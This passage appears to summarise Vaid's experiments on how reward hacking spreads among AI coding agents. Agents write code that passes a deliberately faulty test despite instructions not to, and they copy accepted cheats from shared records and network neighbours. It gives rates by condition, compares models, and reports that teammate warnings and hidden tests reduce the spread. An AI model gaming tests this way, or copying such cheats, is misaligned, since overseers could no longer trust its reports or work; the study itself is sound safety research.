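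Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail that test. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check applied these labels, so a successful cheat was labelled "accepted".

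Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one line telling team members that any program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. The table shows this and other comparisons, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Condition | Cheated | Control | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
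| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% | Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Told how acceptance works, no other work visible | 44% | Not told, empty record | 6% |
| Cheat labelled accepted | 96% | Same label, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| New problem after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem after an empty record | 32% |
| Fresh agent with notes from one that saw a cheat | 39% | Fresh agent with notes from one that saw an empty record | 32% |
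| At least one neighbour in a network cheated | 44% | No neighbour cheated | 2% |

A low rate of cheating among individual agents can therefore matter a lot in a group. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat. If one does, the record will show the others a method that works.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or the record may show them a method they would not have thought of. The audit result supports the first, because only the label had changed, not the code. But 68% is still high, which supports the second. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

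Cheating carried over strongly to a new problem within the same conversation, but hardly at all through written notes. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The figures for neighbours are weaker evidence than the label experiments, because something besides copying may have led agents in the same part of a network to cheat. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat.

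Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments began with a cheat Vaid had planted. The experiments show that a visible example can greatly change how likely agents are to cheat, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

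Honest agents could use the same channels to slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two did. Warnings were less effective once the record had already marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents copied such a cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.
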